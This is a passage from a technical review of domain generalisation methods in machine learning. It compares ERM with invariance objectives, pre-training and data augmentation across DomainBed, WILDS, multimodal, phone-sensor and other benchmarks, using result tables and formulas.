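| Mixup | 66.7 | 63.8 | 69.0 |
| MLDG | 66.7 | 64.0 | 68.7 |
| **ERM** | **66.6** | **63.2** | **68.7** |
| MTL | 66.2 | 63.5 | 68.5 |
| DANN | 66.1 | 63.4 | 67.7 |
| ARM | 66.1 | 62.2 | 68.1 |
| RSC | 66.1 | 62.7 | 68.2 |
| C-DANN | 65.6 | 62.2 | 68.2 |
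| V-REx | 65.6 | 60.6 | 68.2 |
| IRM | 65.4 | 62.0 | 66.9 |
| Group DRO | 64.8 | 62.7 | 67.9 |
| MMD | 63.3 | 60.7 | 66.9 |

With training-domain validation, four algorithms scored above ERM and nine below. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that no algorithm beats ERM by more than one point under any selection rule, and that none of the improvements is statistically significant. Their results include one exception to the first claim, since CORAL beats ERM by 1.8 points with cross-validation.

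With training-domain validation, nearly every algorithm gets the same score on the MNIST datasets, so averaging over all seven datasets also makes the differences look smaller than they are on natural images. On the five natural-image datasets, CORAL averages 64.6% and ERM 63.3%, and CORAL is ahead on each one, which suggests a small but real benefit. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz advise practitioners to use either ERM or CORAL.

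The choice of pre-trained backbone mattered more. When they replaced the ResNet-50 with the smaller ResNet-18, also pre-trained on ImageNet, ERM's average on the same five datasets fell by 5.3 points. They suspect that among networks pre-trained on ImageNet, accuracy on a new domain depends mainly on ImageNet accuracy. Removing augmentation from the ResNet-50 runs lowered the average by only 0.8 points, although accuracy on TerraIncognita fell by 4.6 points and three of the datasets improved slightly. This probably understates the value of augmentation, because the backbones had already been pre-trained with it.

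IRM's 1.2-point deficit comes almost entirely from DomainNet, where it scored 33.9% against ERM's 40.9%. MMD did even worse on that dataset, at 23.4%, with a standard error of 9.5 points. Both methods become nearly identical to ERM when the penalty weight is small enough, so a better choice of weight would probably have avoided most of this loss. The low averages therefore partly reflect how hard these methods are to tune.

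ERM also performed about as well as the best previously published methods. On the four datasets with enough earlier results, it averaged 81.9% accuracy, compared with 81.6% for the best published competitors, picked separately for each dataset. Some of those competitors used a ResNet-18, so Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not claim to have refuted those results.

### When target data guide the selection

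Oracle selection raised ERM's average by 2.1 points. It also changed which methods did best, above all on Colored MNIST:

| Colored MNIST, mean of three targets | Training-domain validation | Oracle |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 51.5% | 57.8% |
| CORAL | 51.5% | 58.6% |
| DANN | 51.5% | 57.0% |
| IRM | 52.0% | 67.7% |
| V-REx | 51.8% | 67.0% |

With training-domain validation, all fourteen algorithms scored about 10% on the domain where the colours are reversed, which means they had learned to predict the label from colour. The oracle scores show that the random search included IRM and V-REx settings that relied less on colour. Training-domain validation did not select these settings, because ignoring colour lowers accuracy on the training domains. An invariance objective that works as intended can therefore bring no benefit if the practitioner has only training-domain data for choosing its penalty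 weight.

On the five natural-image datasets, however, oracle selection reduced CORAL's lead over ERM from 1.3 points to 0.6, and IRM scored below ERM on all five.

Small differences in these tables deserve little weight. ERM reached 46.2% on TerraIncognita with cross-validation in Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's first preprint, which covered nine algorithms, but 41.4% in the published version with the same selection rule. This 4.8-point gap is larger than any lead over ERM in the table of averages.

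Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz caution that a negative result applies only to the setting tested, so a better implementation or another dataset could still favour a penalty. They also question whether some of the datasets pose a sensible problem, since anyone who needed to classify cartoons could label a few, and they suggest hospitals and cities as more realistic domains. A later paper, *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024), argues that the standard protocol may leak information about the test data, which would make the scores overstate how well models handle unseen domains.

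### The WILDS baselines

WILDS has the more realistic domains, and its results point the same way. Koh and colleagues trained CORAL and IRM alongside ERM.

| Dataset and measure | ERM | CORAL | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, accuracy at a new hospital | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 |
| iWildCam, macro F1 at new cameras | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 |
| FMoW, accuracy in the worst region | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 |

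Macro F1 combines precision and recall for each species and then averages over species, so rare animals count as much as common ones. CORAL's gain of 1.8 points on iWildCam is the only improvement in the table. The large differences on Camelyon17 are weak evidence of harm because accuracy there varies so much from one training run to the next. The Camelyon17 networks started from random weights, so pre-training cannot explain why the penalties brought no gain there.

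### Two kinds of shift

The main reply to DomainBed is that an average over datasets can hide that a method works well on some shifts and badly on others. *OoD-Bench* (2021) develops this reply by separating two kinds of shift. According to the summary in *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026), the test inputs in a diversity shift come from a region that the training data do not cover, while the process that generates the data stays the same. Sketches are an example for a model trained on photographs. In a correlation shift, a spurious correlation from the training data changes or reverses at test time, as the one between colour and label does in Colored MNIST.

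*OoD-Bench* estimates how much diversity shift and correlation shift a dataset contains. Most datasets have one kind and very little of the other. In tests of a range of algorithms on both groups of datasets, run with modified DomainBed code, most algorithms did better on one group than on the other. The best choice of algorithm therefore depends on which kind of shift a dataset has.

DomainBed's figures fit this account. On Colored MNIST, its clearest case of correlation shift, IRM and V-REx beat ERM by more than nine points with oracle selection. CORAL and DANN, whose penalties are not sensitive to changes in the link between colour and label, stayed within a point of ERM. On PACS, OfficeHome and DomainNet, where the main change is in style, CORAL did better than ERM and IRM did worse.

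This weakens the general claim that invariance objectives are no better than ERM, but it helps little in practice. Measuring which kind of shift a model will face requires data from the target domain, which is unavailable in domain generalisation. Practitioners can only judge from what they know about the task, such as whether the new hospital will have a different scanner or a different mix of patients. Even if they expect a correlation shift, choosing the penalty weight is still difficult.

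### An explanation by model complexity

Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, offer a different explanation for the erratic rankings. They argue that the methods differ mostly in how strongly they restrict model complexity, and that accuracy on a new domain depends on restricting it by the right amount, regardless of the method.

Their argument starts from a bound on the error to expect in a new domain. Suppose that the m source domains are independent draws from some distribution over domains, that they supply n examples in total, divided equally between them, and that the loss lies between 0 and 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, every predictor in a class F satisfies

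expected error in a new domain ≤ source error + 2Rₙ(F) + 2Rₘ(F) + 3√(ln(2/δ)/2n) + 3√(ln(2/δ)/2m)

R is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how closely the losses of some predictor in the class can match a random sequence of plus and minus signs. A class that can fit random signs can also fit chance patterns in the training data. The usual bound for a single domain has only the terms in n. The terms in m appear because a model can also overfit to the particular domains in the training set, and these terms are large because m is small. The best model for a new domain should therefore be simpler than the best model for the source domains.

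The bound supports this argument only qualitatively. At 90% confidence (δ = 0.05) with three source domains, as in PACS, the last term alone is 2.35. The loss cannot exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. The last term drops below 1 only with 17 or more source domains. Photographs, paintings and sketches are also not independent draws from any obvious distribution.

The experiments provide better support. Li and colleagues first trained linear classifiers on frozen features from DINO, a family of vision models pre-trained without labels. A single hyperparameter controls the complexity of such a classifier, so they could search its whole range. On all six datasets, the classifiers needed stronger regularisation to perform best on an unseen domain than to perform best on the source domains.

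They then trained small two-layer networks on frozen ResNet-18 features with eight algorithms, including ERM, CORAL, MMD, IRM and V-REx, and measured each network's complexity from the size of its weights. Accuracy on the unseen domain first rose and then fell as complexity increased. ERM alone, saved at different points during training, covered about the same range of accuracy as all eight algorithms across their settings (roughly six points on PACS), so when to stop training mattered about as much as which algorithm to use.

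This evidence is correlational and comes from small classifiers on frozen features. Complexity also cannot be the whole explanation, because in Colored MNIST the rule that fails, predicting the label from colour, takes a less complex model than recognising the digit.

If the account is right, one should choose the strength of regularisation by testing on whole domains held out from training. For the linear classifiers, this gave higher accuracy than validating on held-out examples from the training domains: it raised accuracy from 38.8% to 45.4% on TerraIncognita and from 70.6% to 74.3% on PACS with the larger DINO model, and made almost no difference on VLCS and OfficeHome. In DomainBed, holding out whole domains lowered accuracy, and Zaveri's selection rule, which also used held-out domains, brought no clear gain. Li and colleagues attribute DomainBed's result to its use of only 20 random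 settings, which they consider too few to tune a deep network reliably, but Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report that using more made no significant difference. For now, the evidence for holding out whole domains is good for linear probing but weak for fine-tuning.

*Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) found that ERM was more accurate than dedicated methods on new domains for most problems, but that the dedicated methods lost less accuracy between the source domains and the new one. The paper attributes this to the methods' penalties, which raise source error so much that accuracy on the new domain ends up lower despite the smaller drop. It proposes minimising the penalty only among models whose source error is already as low as possible, and reports significant improvements on images, text and graphs. This would not help on Colored MNIST, where the model with the lowest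 source error uses colour.

### Video, motors and sentiment

Most of this evidence comes from still images and from methods published before 2021. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, tested newer methods on data that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. Their benchmark, MMDG-Bench, compares ERM with eight specialised methods on six datasets. They ran each method with its default settings and ten random ones, used training-domain validation for selection, and trained 7,402 networks in total.

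Only some of the eight methods train for invariance. JAT is closest to the objectives in DomainBed because it trains features against a domain classifier, as DANN does. MOOSA adds self-supervised tasks, such as reassembling shuffled pieces of the inputs. MBCD randomly drops one type of input during training and learns from a running average of its own weights. The table gives mean accuracy in per cent. The last column shows results from Dong and colleagues' training on the target domain itself, which they used to estimate the highest achievable accuracy.

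| Task | ERM | JAT | Best method | Trained on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in an unfamiliar kitchen (video, sound) | 59.8 | 63.0 | 64.9 (MBCD) | 71.1 |
| Actions by humans, animals or cartoon figures (video, sound) | 68.9 | 69.8 | 71.0 (MOOSA) | 92.8 |
| Motor faults at a new running speed (vibration, sound) | 69.9 | 70.9 | 78.2 (MOOSA) | 99.9 |
| Sentiment of speakers in another dataset (video, sound, text) | 65.6 | 66.1 | 66.6 (MOOSA) | 75.2 |

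Dong and colleagues call the gains over ERM marginal, which is fair for two of the four tasks. The best method gained just under one point on sentiment and two points on the second task, where scores vary by about that much between training runs. But "marginal" understates the gains on the other two tasks, which were four to six points in the kitchens with every combination of inputs and more than eight points in fault diagnosis. No method was reliable across tasks, however. MBCD came first in the kitchens with video and sound but last in fault diagnosis, where it scored below ERM.

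The fault-diagnosis result came from a small four-layer convolutional network, whereas the action-recognition backbones had been pre-trained on large video and sound collections. Specialised methods may therefore add more when no strong pre-trained backbone is available. Consistent with this, when Dong and colleagues replaced the action-recognition backbones with pre-trained transformers and reran five of the methods, the best gain over ERM in the kitchens fell from 5.1 points to 0.7. But the tasks differ in many ways besides the backbone, and the transformers were less accurate in the kitchens than the older networks, so they were not simply a stronger starting point.

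The motor result is also weak evidence for invariance penalties as such. JAT gained only one point there. GMP gained 7.6 points. It separates the training signal into a part that serves classification and a part that serves domain invariance, but it also balances the two types of input, and the benchmark does not show which of these helped.

Additional source domains helped more than any method. Adding a second source domain raised ERM's accuracy by 8.5 points in the kitchens and by 7.4 on humans, animals and cartoons. On the motors, going from one source domain to three raised it by 27.3 points. The models trained on more domains also had more training data, so the gains may not come entirely from the variety of domains.

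Large-scale pre-training had the most uneven effect. The largest CLIP model tested, used zero-shot, reached 91.1% on humans, animals and cartoons, 20 points above the best trained method and close to the model trained on the target. In the kitchens it reached only 33.0%, far below ERM. Pre-training on internet images evidently covers cartoon animals much better than fine distinctions between kitchen actions filmed from the cook's point of view.

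### Phone sensors

The targets in Napoli and Borin's phone-sensor benchmark are new datasets or new positions of the phone on the body. It is the only one of these benchmarks that varies the network's initialisation as well as the objective. It combines thirteen objectives with five initialisations and four networks, with each network tested in its original form and with three different changes to its architecture.

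Changing only the objective improved results little. On new datasets, no alternative was significantly better than ERM, and several were significantly worse. On new positions, none differed significantly from ERM. The most competitive alternative was ERM++, a refined version of ordinary training with no invariance penalty. Over the whole hyperparameter search, 41% of CORAL runs beat plain ERM, with an average change of −1.2 points. For V-REx, 34% of runs did, with an average change of −4.6 points.

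Four of the five initialisations used self-supervised pre-training, which learns from sensor recordings without activity labels. Napoli and Borin pre-trained with two such methods, LFR and TF-C, using either the source domains or a separate collection of phone recordings for each. The table compares these four with random initialisation under ERM, averaged over all hyperparameter settings.

| Pre-training method and data | Change on new datasets | Change on new positions |
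|---|---|---|
| LFR, source domains | −0.4 | +0.1 |
| LFR, separate collection | −0.8 | +0.1 |
| TF-C, source domains | −0.4 | +1.5 |
| TF-C, separate collection | −1.5 | +0.4 |

Only TF-C pre-training on the source domains brought a clear gain, and only for new positions. With hyperparameters selected on source data, the gain was a statistically significant 1.9 points, and it reached 3.9 points for one of the four networks. These results do not contradict the large effects of pre-training on images, because pre-training on the source domains gives the network only examples it would see anyway, and the separate collection is tiny compared with ImageNet or CLIP's 400 million pairs.

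Combinations did better than single changes. The best combination for new positions used ERM++, LFR pre-training on the source domains, and DDG, an architecture whose filters adapt to each input. It scored 52.5%, 4.9 points above plain ERM. V-REx with the same initialisation and architecture gained 4.2 points, so an invariance penalty can be part of a strong combination even if it does nothing by itself. However, Napoli and Borin ranked the 260 combinations by target accuracy, so the winner's margin is partly luck, and a practitioner without target data could not have known which to pick.

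Choosing when to stop training was also difficult. For the ten best combinations that changed all three components, checkpoints chosen on source data beat plain ERM by an average of 2.3 points on new datasets and 2.0 on new positions. Checkpoints chosen by the oracle beat it by 4.3 and 7.6 points, so source-only selection recovered 53% and 26% of the oracle's gains. The real loss from source-only selection is probably somewhat smaller, because some of the oracle's advantage is chance. It picked the best of about 100 checkpoints using the same target data that supplied the final score, whereas DomainBed's oracle used only the final network from each run.

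## Data augmentation: supplying the variation that the training data lack

An invariance objective relies on differences between the source domains to reveal which features to ignore. With data augmentation, the practitioner makes that choice. Suppose a random transformation t changes some attribute of an image, such as its colour, but never its label. Training on transformed copies minimises

R(f) = (1/n) Σ E[ ℓ(f(t(xᵢ)), yᵢ) ]

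where E is the average over the random choice of t. A predictor that relies on the altered attribute gives different answers for copies that share a label, and this raises its loss.

Colored MNIST illustrates the effect. In 100 images from its two source domains, colour matches the label in about 85 and the digit matches it in about 75, so ERM learns to rely on colour. Suppose every image is then copied in the other colour with the same label. Colour matches the label in only about 15 of the copies, so it matches in 100 of the 200 images, which is no better than guessing. The digit still matches in about 150. Colour also adds no information to the digit, because every image now appears once in red and once in green with the same label. A network that fits these data well should score about 75% in the test domain, where colour alone is right 10% of the time.

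This needs no domain labels or penalty weight and would work with a single source domain. But the practitioner has to know that colour is irrelevant to the task, because the same recolouring would ruin a classifier that distinguishes ripe from unripe tomatoes. The practitioner also has to commit to the augmentation in advance, because validation on unaltered source images would again favour a network that uses colour.

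### Generic augmentation

Most common augmentations were not designed for new domains. Random crops, flips and slight colour changes are the standard set. RandAugment randomly picks further operations, such as rotation, shearing or contrast changes, from a fixed list, and the practitioner tunes their number and strength on validation data. TrivialAugment applies one random operation at a random strength and needs no tuning. AugMix combines several simple operations at random.

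In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021) gave early evidence that such methods can help with natural shifts, which Taori and colleagues had doubted. They introduced ImageNet-R and tested ImageNet-trained networks on it. Besides AugMix, they tried style transfer, which repaints training photographs in the style of artworks, and their own DeepAugment. DeepAugment randomly damages an image-to-image network, for example by zeroing or negating some of its weights, and then passes each photograph through it. The output shows the same object with unusual textures and distortions. The table gives error rates in per cent on ordinary photographs of the 200 ImageNet-R classes and on the renditions.

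| Network | Error on photographs | Error on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 7.9 | 63.9 |
| with pre-training on ImageNet-21K | 7.0 | 62.8 |
| with random speckle noise | 8.1 | 62.1 |
| with AugMix | 7.1 | 58.9 |
| with style transfer | 8.9 | 58.5 |
| with DeepAugment | 7.5 | 57.8 |
| with DeepAugment and AugMix | 8.0 | 53.2 |
| ResNet-152, a larger network | 6.8 | 58.7 |

DeepAugment and AugMix together lowered the error on artistic renditions by 10.7 points and left the error on photographs almost unchanged. Pre-training on ImageNet-21K, which has about ten times as many labelled images as ImageNet-1K, lowered the error on renditions by only 1.1 points. The comparison is unfair to pre-training in general, because ImageNet's collectors deliberately left out drawings and paintings. Pre-training on about a billion Instagram images brought large improvements, though Hendrycks and colleagues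 point out that artistic renditions are common on Instagram.

The same augmentations did little against other shifts. A ResNet-50 trained on North American shopfront images from 2019 had an error rate of 27.2% on similar images, 28.6% on images from an older camera and 56.7% on images from France. No augmentation helped much on the French images, because French shops differ in architecture and design, which none of these operations alter. On clothing photographs with changes in size, viewpoint, zoom or occlusion, every method performed about as well as the baseline. *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* likewise reports that augmentation brings large gains in many cases but that no method is always best.

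### Targeted augmentation

If augmentation helps only when it alters what differs between domains, one can design it for that purpose. Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, add that it should not alter everything that differs. They sort features by whether they vary between domains and whether they predict the label in new ones. For camera traps, the classification looks like this:

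| Feature | Varies between cameras | Predicts the species at new cameras | Augmentations that randomise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance of the animal | No | Yes | None |
| Direction the animal faces | No | No | Generic |
| Habitat, such as savanna or forest | Yes | Yes | Domain-invariant |
| Background details, such as the number of trees | Yes | No | Domain-invariant, targeted |

Habitat helps identify the animals, many of which are blurred, distant or half hidden, because an elephant is more likely in a Kenyan savanna than in a Guatemalan forest. A domain-invariant augmentation removes this information along with the irrelevant details, whereas a targeted one keeps it.

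Gao and colleagues analyse the difference in a linear regression problem with D training domains and unlimited examples from each. The label depends partly on robust attributes of the domain, like habitat. With few domains, a model can also infer the habitat from spurious attributes, much as someone who knows only five cameras could recognise the savanna one by its two trees. This fails at the next camera. Let C be the extra error, compared with the best linear predictor, of a model that ignores every domain-dependent feature, and let p be the number of such features. The expected extra error is then

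- at least C · (1 − D/p) with generic augmentation or none, if D is smaller than p
- exactly C with domain-invariant augmentation, however many domains there are
- at most C times a quantity that shrinks like (log D)/D with targeted augmentation, once D is large enough.

Consider, for example, a case with five robust and 500 spurious features that vary ten times as much between domains as within them. With 200 training domains, the bounds imply that the extra error is at least 0.60C without augmentation and at most 0.06C with targeted augmentation. More images from the same 200 domains would not close this gap, so generic augmentation does not help here. In simulations, however, generic augmentation did help when examples were scarce.

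For real data, Gao and colleagues designed one targeted augmentation per dataset. On iWildCam, they cut out the animal and pasted it onto an empty frame from a training camera that had also photographed that species. This changes the background but keeps the habitat roughly the same.

On Camelyon17 they use stain colour jitter, an existing method from pathology. The logarithm of a pixel's brightness indicates how much dye the tissue absorbed, so the software can estimate the amounts S of the dyes, vary them, and convert the result back into an image:

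S = −log(x) · M⁻¹,  S′ = αS + β,  x′ = exp(−S′ · M)

The matrix M describes the colours of the dyes, α is a random number close to 1, and β is a random number close to 0. Cell shapes do not change.

The third dataset, BirdCalls, contains 4,897 five-second recordings of 31 bird species, or of no bird, from 12 microphones. The augmentation pastes a bird's call into a birdless recording from the same region, which preserves informative background sounds such as local insects. It also varies the volume settings. The next table gives performance on new cameras, hospitals and microphones. LISA blends images of the same class from different domains to encourage invariance.

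| Method | iWildCam, macro F1 | Camelyon17, accuracy | BirdCalls, macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 30.2 | 65.2 | 27.8 |
| RandAugment | 33.3 | 75.3 | – |
| Random frequency filters | – | – | 31.8 |
| MixUp (blends pairs of examples) | 28.9 | 69.4 | 26.3 |
| CutMix (pastes patches between images) | 28.4 | 60.9 | – |
| LISA | 29.6 | 73.6 | 29.4 |
| CORAL | 30.3 | 62.3 | 27.7 |
| IRM | 27.8 | 62.4 | 28.3 |
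| Targeted augmentation | 36.5 | 90.5 | 37.8 |

Targeted augmentation beat the best alternative by 3.2 points on iWildCam, 15.2 on Camelyon17 and 6.0 on BirdCalls. CORAL and IRM never gained more than half a point over training without augmentation. The Camelyon17 gain, an average over 20 runs, is much too large to be explained by variation between runs, and the jitter also cut the standard error from 2.6 to 0.9 points. To select models, Gao and colleagues used the separate WILDS validation domains for iWildCam and Camelyon17, but only recordings from the training microphones for BirdCalls.

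On iWildCam, targeted augmentation produced effective robustness, but generic augmentation did not. The invariance methods also produced some effective robustness, but most of them scored lower on images from new cameras than the network trained without augmentation.

To test whether habitat matters, Gao and colleagues repeated the experiment with backgrounds from any camera and any region. Performance fell from 36.5 to 34.7 on iWildCam and from 37.8 to 33.7 on BirdCalls. These indiscriminate versions still beat training without augmentation by 4.5 and 5.9 points, though the linear theory predicts that they should do worse. Most of the benefit evidently came from removing the spurious details, and a smaller part came from preserving the habitat.

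Targeted augmentation adds much less when the starting model is stronger. A large CLIP model fine-tuned without it already reached 96.0% at the new hospital and 43.5 at new cameras, and adding it raised these to 97.1% and 45.5. These small gains are consistent with the idea that pre-training had already supplied much of the same variation.

### Augmentation that goes too far

Several of the methods Gao and colleagues compared made performance worse. CutMix lowered accuracy on Camelyon17 by 4.3 points, perhaps because it mixes the cell structures of two patches. On BirdCalls, SpecAugment, which blanks out parts of the spectrogram, lowered macro F1 from 27.8 to 22.8. An augmentation that is harmless at low strength can also become destructive at high strength, as when a brightness change turns a photograph almost white.

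Aminbeidokhti, Guerrero Peña and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Generalization by Rejecting Extreme Augmentations*, try to use strong transformations without this damage. Their method, DCAug, makes a weak version of each training image with a flip, a crop and slight colour changes, and a strong version with a further random operation from an unusually wide range. It then computes a reward for both:

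reward = (1 − λ) · loss of the current network − λ · loss of the teacher

The teacher is a slowly moving average of the network's past weights. A high loss for the current network suggests that it can still learn from the image, while a high loss for the teacher suggests that the image is no longer recognizable. The network trains on the strongly augmented version of an image if that version's reward is at least as high as that of the weakly augmented one. A variant computes both losses with a network that predicts the image's domain instead of its label.

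The table shows accuracy on the five DomainBed datasets, with an ImageNet-pre-trained ResNet-50 and training-domain validation. Aminbeidokhti and colleagues took the CORAL scores from earlier work.

| Method | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | DomainNet | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, weak augmentation | 84.2 | 77.3 | 67.6 | 47.8 | 44.0 | 64.2 |
| RandAugment | 86.1 | 78.7 | 67.8 | 44.7 | 44.0 | 64.3 |
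| TrivialAugment, widest range | 85.6 | 78.6 | 68.9 | 48.3 | 43.7 | 65.0 |
| CORAL | 86.2 | 78.8 | 68.7 | 47.6 | 41.5 | 64.5 |
| DCAug with domain classifier | 86.1 | 78.9 | 68.8 | 48.7 | 43.7 | 65.2 |
| DCAug with label classifier | 86.1 | 78.6 | 68.3 | 49.3 | 43.8 | 65.2 |
| DCAug, averaged weights | 88.4 | 78.8 | 70.4 | 51.1 | 46.4 | 67.0 |

Rejecting extreme images raised the mean by only 0.2 points over TrivialAugment at the same strength. DCAug beat ERM by 0.9 to 1.5 points on TerraIncognita, which is about as large as the variation between runs, and scored slightly below ERM on DomainNet. The version with averaged weights did clearly better, but it uses the teacher itself as the final classifier. It was not compared with an ERM model that also has averaged weights, so the results cannot separate the effect of averaging from that of augmentation. DCAug is also sensitive to how the reward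 is defined. Measuring diversity with a domain classifier and consistency with a label classifier lowered accuracy on PACS to 81.8%, below ERM.

Strengthening TrivialAugment by widening its range raised mean accuracy on new domains from 64.7% to 65.0% but lowered it on the source domains from 84.4% to 84.0%, so tuning the range by source accuracy would again have selected the weaker augmentation. DCAug avoided this trade-off, with 84.5% on the source domains.

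### Learning the transformation

Nobody can write down a formula for everything that distinguishes two hospitals' slides. A generative network can learn the change from examples. CycleGAN, for instance, needs only a collection of images from domain A and another from domain B, without matching pairs. One generator G turns A-images into B-images, and a second generator F does the reverse. Two further networks learn to distinguish generated images from real ones, which pushes the generators towards realistic output. Training also penalises

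‖F(G(a)) − a‖ + ‖G(F(b)) − b‖

so that a translated image must contain enough information to recover the original. The classifier then trains on the translated images with their original labels.

Learned transformations share a weakness with feature matching. If tumours are more common in domain B than in domain A, the generator can make its output look more like B by adding tumours to healthy tissue, which makes the label wrong. The generator also learns only the variation between the domains it was trained on.

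Robey, Pappas and Hassani (2021), in *Model-Based Domain Generalization*, combine a learned transformation with an invariance constraint. They use MUNIT, a translation network that encodes the content of an image separately from its style. Replacing the style code with random numbers gives the same content in a new style. The classifier must then fit the labels while giving nearly the same prediction for an image x and its restyled version x̃. At each step, training lowers

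loss on x + λ · d(f(x), f(x̃))

where d measures how far the two predictions differ. If this difference is larger than a chosen margin, the software raises λ, and if it is smaller, the software lowers λ. The penalty weight therefore adjusts itself during training, although the practitioner still has to set the margin. Unlike CORAL's penalty, this one compares two versions of one image, so it does not push domains with different label frequencies towards the same predictions.

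| Accuracy, % | ERM | Best other method | Model-based method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 73.3 | 62.1 (ARM) | 94.8 |
| FMoW, overall | 51.3 | 51.1 (IRM) | 52.3 |
| Colored MNIST, mean of three targets | 36.7 | 40.7 (DANN) | 68.5 |
| PACS | 83.0 | 83.7 (MTL) | 85.6 |

Robey and colleagues selected models on held-out source domains for Colored MNIST and PACS, and on the separate validation domains provided for the two WILDS datasets. The gains were large where colour was the main problem. The gain was one point on satellite images, where later years may differ in buildings as well as light. On PACS, the gain came mostly from sketches, where accuracy rose from 74.8% to 85.2%, while accuracy on art fell from 83.2% to 80.6%.

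Colored MNIST also allows a direct comparison between augmentation and the constraint, because Robey and colleagues ran both with the same learned transformation.

| Training | Mean of three targets | Target with reversed colours |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 36.7 | 10.0 |
| ERM on restyled images | 48.3 | 22.5 |
| Constraint replaced by a fixed penalty weight | 58.1 | 27.2 |
| Full method | 68.5 | 63.5 |

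The full method did about as well as IRM with oracle selection in DomainBed (67.7%), but without using target data. MUNIT's recolouring was probably incomplete, because perfect recolouring would have made plain augmentation sufficient, as in the example with 100 images. The constraint keeps raising λ until the predictions agree, which may explain why it made better use of imperfect copies. This result is among the clearest successes for invariance on these benchmarks, and the invariance is to specific, learned changes rather than to whatever differs between the source domains. *Domain Invariant Representation Learning with Domain Density Transformations* (Nguyen, Gal and Tran, 2021) applies the same idea to the features instead of the predictions, also with transformations learned by generative networks, and reports results competitive with the best methods of the time.

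### Images from diffusion models

Text-to-image models can supply variation that no source domain contains. Diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion learn to remove noise from images, guided by a caption. To augment a dataset, researchers usually add noise to a real training image and have the model remove it, guided by a caption that names the class. A strength setting between 0 and 1 sets how much noise is added, so the result is close to the original at 0.1 and largely a new picture at 0.9.

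In *Diffusion-Based Data Augmentation for Image Recognition*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) reimplemented the main methods of this kind in one codebase. To measure performance on new domains, they trained classifiers on 20 photographs for each of DomainNet's 345 classes, with and without generated images, and tested them on all six domains.

| DomainNet test domain | Accuracy without generated images | Best of five diffusion methods |
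|---|---|---|
| Photographs (source) | 24.5% | 49.7% |
| Clip art | 6.4% | 31.6% |
| Paintings | 6.0% | 24.7% |
| Sketches | 2.3% | 24.9% |
| Infographics | 1.6% | 11.0% |
| Quick line drawings | 0.8% | 5.1% |

The gains are large, but they do not show that a classifier can handle a domain nobody anticipated. The captions named the target domains, as in "a sketch image of a" followed by the class. Stable Diffusion had also trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images, which very likely include many sketches and paintings. Part of the improvement came from having more training data, since accuracy on ordinary photographs also doubled. Accuracy on quick line drawings stayed near 5%, probably because they look unlike anything the generator can produce.

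Generated images can also carry wrong labels when classes differ in subtle ways. On a collection of 810 species of animals, plants and fungi, four diffusion methods each lowered accuracy, from 41.9% without generated images to between 32.9% and 39.0%. When the task was only to identify one of 123 broader orders, the same methods scored between 53.2% and 55.4%, against 55.0% without generated images. On blood cells, with 25 real images per class, results ranged from 70.4% to 87.3%, against 77.7% without generated images. These tests involve no change of domain, so they isolate the effect of wrong labels. The least harmful method on the species task used an unmodified generator and changed the real images only slightly.

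Realistic synthetic weather has been disappointing too. *Let Synthetic Data Shine* (2025) reports that adding diffusion-generated fog and rain to clear daytime images did not significantly improve object detectors in real fog and rain, and sometimes made them worse. The suggested reason is that detectors learn artefacts of the generator, such as fog whose density varies in physically impossible ways. Simpler methods remain hard to beat for corruptions such as noise and blur. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) notes that the top models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, use only rule-based augmentation.

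## Pre-training, augmentation and invariance compared by type of shift

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz gave every natural-image method in DomainBed the same pre-training and augmentation, so their results don't show how the three approaches compare. In *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (2021), Olivia Wiles and colleagues at DeepMind compared pre-training, augmentation and invariance objectives with one another. They tested 19 methods on six datasets, trained more than 85,000 networks, and controlled which type of shift each network faced.

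### Shifts as changes in attribute frequencies

The DeepMind team describes each image by a list of attributes, one of which is the label. For a tissue patch, the attributes might be the presence of a tumour and the hospital. With K attributes y₁ to y_K, the distribution of images x splits into two factors:

p(x, y₁, …, y_K) = p(y₁, …, y_K) · p(x | y₁, …, y_K)

The first factor describes how often each combination of attributes occurs, and the second describes what images with that combination look like. The central assumption is that a shift changes only the first factor.

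The running example is dSprites, a set of small drawings of ellipses, hearts and squares, coloured red, green or blue. The network has to name the shape. In the test data, all nine combinations of shape and colour are equally common. The training data depart from this in one of three ways:

- Spurious correlation: each shape has its own colour, for example red for ellipses, except in N images drawn from all the combinations.
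- Low-data drift: red and green shapes are plentiful, but there are only N blue ones.
- Unseen data shift: there are no blue shapes at all. At least two other colours must appear, so that the network has a chance to learn that colour does not matter.

For a label y and one other attribute a, p(y, a) = p(y | a) · p(a). A spurious correlation changes p(y | a) and the other two shifts change p(a), so the three together can produce any shift in these two attributes. Spurious correlation corresponds roughly to the correlation shift of *OoD-Bench*, and unseen data shift to its diversity shift.

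If the frequencies are known, weighting each training image by its test frequency divided by its training frequency can correct for some shifts. When blue shapes make up 1% of the training data and a third of the test data, each blue image gets a weight of about 33. This makes the few blue images count for more but adds no variety. Under unseen data shift there are no blue images to weight, so the practitioner has to create some by augmentation or find features that do not depend on colour.

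### Results by shift

The 19 methods include three of the invariance objectives discussed earlier (IRM, CORAL and DANN), four ready-made augmentation schemes, learned augmentation with a version of CycleGAN, and ImageNet pre-training. Of the other ten, five are network architectures and five take other approaches, such as Mixup and SagNet. The baseline was a ResNet trained with oversampling of rare parts of the training distribution, so it differed slightly from plain ERM.

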